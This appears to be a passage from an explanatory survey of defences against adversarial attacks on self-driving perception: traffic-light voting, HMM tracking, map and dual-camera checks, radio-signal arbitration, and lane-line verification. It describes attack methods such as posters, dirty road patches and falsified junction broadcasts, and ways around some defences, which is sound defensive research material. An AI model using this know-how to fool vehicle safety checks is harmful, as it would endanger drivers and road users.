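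Fischer and colleagues applied smoothing to segmentation, where every pixel needs its own label. One unstable pixel could invalidate a guarantee for the whole image, so their method leaves a pixel unlabelled if its predicted label varies too much between noisy copies. They tested it on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. With images processed at half size, an ordinary network labelled 96% of pixels correctly and took 0.4 seconds per image. The certified version labelled 88% correctly, left 6% unlabelled and took 76 seconds per image.

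The certified radius was 0.17. A full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, so a perturbation within that radius, spread evenly over all of them, would change each by less than a fiftieth of one brightness level. A poster that covers 30 × 30 pixels and changes each value by 0.1 creates a perturbation of size about 5.2, thirty times the certified radius.

This seems to be the closest certification has come to traffic lights and lane lines. Cityscapes labels traffic lights but not their colours, and it counts lane lines as part of the road. Fischer and colleagues report averages over all classes, with no separate result for traffic lights.

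### Guarantees against patches

Other certified defences assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, instead of on the size of the change. One approach has the network classify one narrow strip of the picture at a time and counts each result as a vote. Suppose a picture is 64 columns wide and each strip covers 8 neighbouring columns, wrapping around at the edge, which gives 64 strips. A patch 10 columns wide can touch at most 10 + 8 − 1 = 17 of them. If 50 strips vote for red and 10 for green, the patch can turn at most 17 red votes green. Red still wins by 33 to 27, whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

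Nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for traffic-light colours or lane lines, and both are hard cases. The vote works only if most strips contain evidence about the answer, but a traffic light fills just a few strips of a full camera image. A poster twice as wide as the light, hung directly below it, touches every vertical strip that contains the light. Horizontal strips could separate the two, but the attacker could then hang the poster beside the light. The dirty road patch is harder still to defend against, because it is wider than a lane and at least 24 m long, so few strips would show the lane ahead without the patch.

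## What can the rest of the car check?

A car can check its network's answer against other evidence without changing the network. This evidence can be earlier images, a second camera, a stored map or a radio message from the junction. An attacker then has to fool the network and make the false answer fit the other evidence. ATLAS made this hard to do with the printed posters, which had no effect where a second light applied to the car. But the other evidence can also be wrong, and some of it gives an attacker a new target.

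### Voting over five images

The simplest check over time is a majority vote, in which the car accepts a colour only if at least three of the last five images agree on it. Suppose the detector misreads red as green in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The vote is wrong if three, four or five images are wrong:

P(wrong vote) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Voting makes occasional mistakes rarer but frequent ones even more common. The vote is wrong 16% of the time if p is 0.3, and 94% of the time if p is 0.8.

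A fixed poster also breaks the assumption of independence, because successive images show it at nearly the same size, angle and brightness. Suppose it fools the detector in 60% of images on one half of the approach and in none on the other half. The average is still 30%, but the vote is wrong 68% of the time on the bad half and about 34% overall, which is slightly worse than trusting single images.

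A vote over more images takes longer to register a real change of colour. With 21 images and independent errors at p = 0.3, the vote is wrong less than 3% of the time, but the new colour needs a majority of 11 images. At 20 images a second that takes 0.55 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 8 m.

To reduce this lag, *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which keeps a running probability for each colour. The team built the system for the University of Toronto's entry in a student self-driving competition. For each image, the software first adjusts the probabilities for the chance that the light has changed, then multiplies each one by the detector's evidence for that colour.

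Suppose the car calculates a 99% probability that a light is red, and the light has a 1% chance of changing between two images. If the detector favours green by 4 to 1 in each image, the probability of green rises to 7%, 27% and 60% over three images. If it favours green by 99 to 1, the probability reaches 67% after one image. An attack that makes the detector very confident can therefore fool the car in fewer images.

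The model also includes the legal order of colours, so it can resist a green light that seems to turn red without a yellow phase. However, lights in North America go directly from red to green, so the order gives no protection against a false change from red to green, which is the most dangerous kind. It could help in Germany, where red and yellow appear together before green.

Tracking raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.0% on about 10,000 test images, which included hidden and flashing lights. Wu and colleagues did not test attacks. They assumed that false detections rarely appear twice in the same place, but a poster can cause a false detection in the same place in every image.

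### Maps and neighbouring lights

A stored map lets the car ignore a light detected where none should be. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, mapped more than 4,000 lights and recorded which movements each one controls. As in ATLAS, the check must tolerate small position errors. Polley and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepted any detection inside a 1.5 m sphere around a mapped light. If a light is 1 m tall, the top of a poster directly below it is half a metre from the light's centre, so a false green near the top of the poster could pass the check.

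Maps also go out of date when workers add or move a light. Wu and colleagues therefore track lights that are missing from the map, and use each light's apparent size to estimate its distance. Tracking starts after two detections in a row. This protects the car from an old map but could also make it accept a fake light that ATLAS would discard. As a compromise, the car could stop for an unmapped red light but never drive on because of an unmapped green one. An attacker could still use a fake red light to block traffic.

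The ATLAS map also groups the lights that control the same movement, which should always show the same colour. If the car obeys the red light whenever two disagree, a single poster can't make it run a red light, though one false red can still stop it at a green signal.

### Two cameras with different views

A second camera helps most against attacks that affect only one lens, such as a coloured film or a well-aimed laser. It helps less against a poster, which both cameras can see.

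In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) combined a mid-range camera, which covers 50°, with a long-range one, which covers 25°. Their software processes each pair of images as follows:

1. It reduces the colours in the mid-range image to 5 bits and applies a small median blur to the long-range one.
2. It runs a detector trained with defensive distillation on both images.
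3. It calculates the entropy of each answer, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The software keeps the answer with the lower entropy.
4. It takes a vote over the last five or seven images, giving more weight to sharp, unobstructed ones.

The third step helps when an attack leaves the network with low confidence, but it can make the result worse when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If one camera gives red a probability of 70% and the other gives green 95%, the software chooses green. Autoware Foundation's *autoware traffic light multi camera fusion* also describes using high-confidence results, so it may have the same weakness.

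Joshi and colleagues added the defences one at a time:

| Defences in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| Filters | 34.2% |
| Filters and distillation | 30.8% |
| The above and the entropy rule | 27.3% |
| The above and a check between cameras | 23.6% |
| The above and voting | 18.2% |

The vote and the check between cameras account for 9.1 of the 19.2 percentage points. The published algorithm has no separate step for that check, so it is unclear how the check differs from the entropy rule.

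The fall to 18.2% is also weak evidence about deliberate attacks on traffic lights, because the tests covered signs as well as lights and many of the disturbances were rain, glare or dirt. The success rate counts every misread object in a disturbed image, even if the network would have misread it without the disturbance. Attacks designed against the complete defence succeeded 26.4% of the time, which eliminates more than two-fifths of the improvement. Only 15 tests used physical disturbances photographed again by a camera, and none measured how a car would drive.

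The vote adds a delay of 167 to 233 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2 to 3 m. Joshi and colleagues report that the system's mean average precision falls by 18.3% with only one of its two cameras.

### A radio message from the junction

Some junctions broadcast the current colour of their lights by radio. A poster or laser doesn't change this message, so the broadcast is a more independent check than a second camera. Lidar can't provide this check because it doesn't measure a lamp's colour. Few junctions broadcast their signals, though, and Polley and colleagues still regard cameras as the only widely available method.

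The car also needs a rule for combining the two sources. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_arbiter* can choose the source with the higher confidence score or give priority to the radio message, and can optionally check whether the two match. If the radio message always takes priority, an attacker only has to falsify that message. If the car requires both sources to show green, an attacker has to fool both to make it run a red light, but can make the car stop by disrupting either one.

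*SECREDAS* (2023) describes a scenario in which a hacked junction broadcasts green in every direction. A roadside unit detects the contradiction, warns nearby road users and sends a request for the lights to switch to a flashing signal. The request may fail because the attacker may also control how the junction responds. The check looks for contradictions, so it would probably miss a false message that shows green in only one direction, but at the wrong time.

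### Is there paint under the lane line?

For lanes, a car can test whether the image contains a line where the network has drawn one. Xu and colleagues built a small network that does this for any lane detector without retraining it:

1. Fit a curve through the detected lane points.
2. At each point on the curve, cut out a short row of pixels at right angles to it.
3. Stack the rows into a straight strip of 128 × 40 pixels.
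4. Classify the strip as real or fake.

After the straightening, a real lane line always runs down the middle of the strip, whichever way the road bends, so the last step needs only three layers. Xu and colleagues trained them on real lanes from the TuSimple dataset and on false curves that start on a real lane line and then veer away. They also used adversarial training.

The check catches more attacks if the developer accepts more false alarms. The table shows the share of false lanes that the check missed. The first two columns of results are for attacks that slightly changed every pixel value, and the last is for a patch that looked smaller further down the road.

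| Real lanes wrongly flagged | Missed, attacker ignores the check | Missed, attacker targets the check | Missed, patch that targets the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| 5% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the defence seems to work well, but a car that checks two lane lines in each of 27 images a second would get almost three false alarms a second. At a rate of 1%, the defence misses half of the attacks that target it.

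The attack on the check may also have been weaker than it could have been. The software could not compute gradients through the straightening step, so Xu and colleagues first fooled the lane detector and then altered the strip separately. Repeating the two stages up to four times made the attack less effective, probably because each stage partly undid the other's changes. They suggest optimising both together in future work.

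The check should work best when there is only asphalt under the false lane. A painted line or white sticker puts a real stripe there, so it would probably pass the check. Xu and colleagues did not test such markings, although a plain white line was the most effective attack on two of the four lane detectors that Sato and Chen compared.

The extra network slowed processing only slightly, from 29.8 to 27 images a second. Xu and colleagues leave open what the car should do after an alarm.

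### How quickly can a lane bend?

A car could reject lanes that bend too sharply for its speed. A path y = c·d² has a radius of about 1/(2c) near the car, and following it at speed v requires a sideways acceleration of v² divided by the radius. If the limit on that acceleration is 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s would reject any radius below 300 m, or any c above about 0.0017. This check would catch attacks that fake a sharp bend but miss the dirty-patch example from earlier, where c = 0.001.

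The car can also compare the lane with its position in earlier images. A Kalman filter predicts where the line should be and moves the estimate only part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

Suppose a line is 1.8 m to the side, an attack makes it appear at 1.3 m, and K is 0.2. The filter's estimate is 1.70 m after one image, 1.46 m after five and 1.35 m after ten. The filter delays the error by a fraction of a second but doesn't remove it if the false line stays in view. It also delays the response to a real change, for example at roadworks.

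In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, Kalman-filtered tracking rejected 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lines made by sunlight, more than any of the image filters did. The result doesn't show how often the tracker rejected real lines.

Cars above Level 2 automation often have detailed maps of lane width and curvature, which could reveal a false bend. But the car has to know its sideways position accurately, because an error of 1 m would make a correct lane line look wrong. An attacker therefore has a reason to falsify the car's satellite position too.

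*Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022) presents LD3, a defence that runs the comparison in the other direction, using detected lane lines to check the car's position. Shen tested it in a simulator and on a full-size self-driving chassis. A disagreement between the lane lines and the position doesn't alone show which is wrong, and if an attacker shifts both by the same amount, there is no disagreement to detect.

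Lidar can pick out lane paint because paint reflects laser light more strongly than asphalt does. This might expose a dirty patch, but a false line in real road paint would look genuine to lidar too. The car can also compare the detected lane with the paths of other cars. If the car ahead drives straight on where the detected lane bends, the bend is suspicious. This check doesn't work on an empty road, and a car changing lanes would cause a false alarm.

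Estimates of other cars' paths can also be wrong. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents an attack that slightly shifts the boxes software draws around other cars. These shifts are hard for consistency checks to detect. The paper's defence tests whether the cars' apparent movements are physically possible.

### Steering carefully when confidence drops

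OpenPilot's network gives a confidence for each lane line. In *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) found that this confidence fell sharply as the car approached a dirty patch, before the car began to drift. OpenPilot then relied less on the lane lines and more on a path that its network predicts directly. The patch had bent this path too, so the car still left its lane.

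Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, used the drop in confidence to switch to a more cautious mode. When confidence falls below a threshold, the system does the following:

1. It takes the most confident lane output from the last seven images, which cover 0.35 seconds.
2. It estimates the uncertainty σ of each lane point. One part of σ comes from the network's own estimate of the noise in the image. The other comes from running the network 20 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.
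3. It moves each lane line inwards by σ. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the space between the lines narrows to a rough triangle.
4. It calculates a cautious path between the narrowed lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain side, and blends it with OpenPilot's path.
5. It brakes and avoids steering towards the edges of the narrowed lane.

If q is the confidence, the blend is

path = (1 − q) · cautious path + q · OpenPilot's path

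For example, if q is 0.3 and the cautious path goes 0.1 m left while OpenPilot's path goes 1.0 m left, the car aims for 0.37 m left.

In a closed-loop simulation at 20 m/s, Jiao and colleagues varied the patch's position and how much of it carried the pattern. The original OpenPilot strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m, far enough to cross a highway lane line. The cautious version strayed 0.1 to 0.4 m and stayed in its lane, which they report as a 55% to 90% improvement. On recorded highway images, where the system could not slow the car down, the deviation fell by 66.8%.

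These are among the best results for any lane defence, partly because the researchers measured where the car went. But they report no attack designed against the new system. An attacker could try to bend the detected lane while keeping the confidence above the threshold, so that the cautious mode never starts. The stored images also protect the car only briefly, because the patch soon appears in all seven. In one test the patch was 96 m long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 20 m/s.

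### The price of a false alarm

Suppose attackers target one junction in a million, and a check catches 98% of attacks but raises a false alarm at 1% of ordinary junctions. The car would then respond to about 10,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. If it braked hard each time, the check would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

An attacker can also trigger the car's response to low confidence on purpose. Lowering a lane detector's confidence is probably easier than making the detected lane bend in a chosen direction. If the car brakes as hard as it can whenever confidence drops, the attacker can cause a rear-end collision without controlling the steering.

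A milder response is safer when the alarm is uncertain. In the earlier example, a 1° steering error took a car at 30 m/s over the lane line in 1.7 seconds. At 15 m/s it would take 3.4 seconds, long enough for many drivers to react. The car could slow gently after one alarm and stop only if several independent checks contradict the network's output.

### Which checks can students build?

Voting is the easiest defence to start with, because it needs only a traffic-light detector and a sequence of images. Students can compare the vote's actual error rate with the rate the formula predicts for independent errors. With a fixed poster, the gap shows how much the errors depend on each other. Students should also measure how long the vote takes to accept a real change of colour.

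The lane check by Xu and colleagues suits a longer project. The network is small, and the researchers trained it on a single graphics card with data from a public dataset. Students could usefully extend the work by testing the check on painted white lines and then designing an attack against both the detector and the check at once.

Students can study radio messages in a simulator. TIER IV's *Traffic Lights Architecture* describes a simulator that stores a light's camera reading and its radio signal separately, so a student could falsify one and leave the other correct. *V2X in Carla*, from autoware-carla-launch, explains how to send a junction's signals to a car in the CARLA simulator.

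Building the uncertainty-based system is closer to a master's thesis, because it changes planning and steering as well as perception. The paper's text is a better guide for rebuilding it than the printed pseudocode, which reverses the condition for choosing the path and uses OpenPilot's original path when confidence is low. Checks against detailed maps or lidar are also better done in a simulator, unless the university already has a mapped test track and a car with the sensors.
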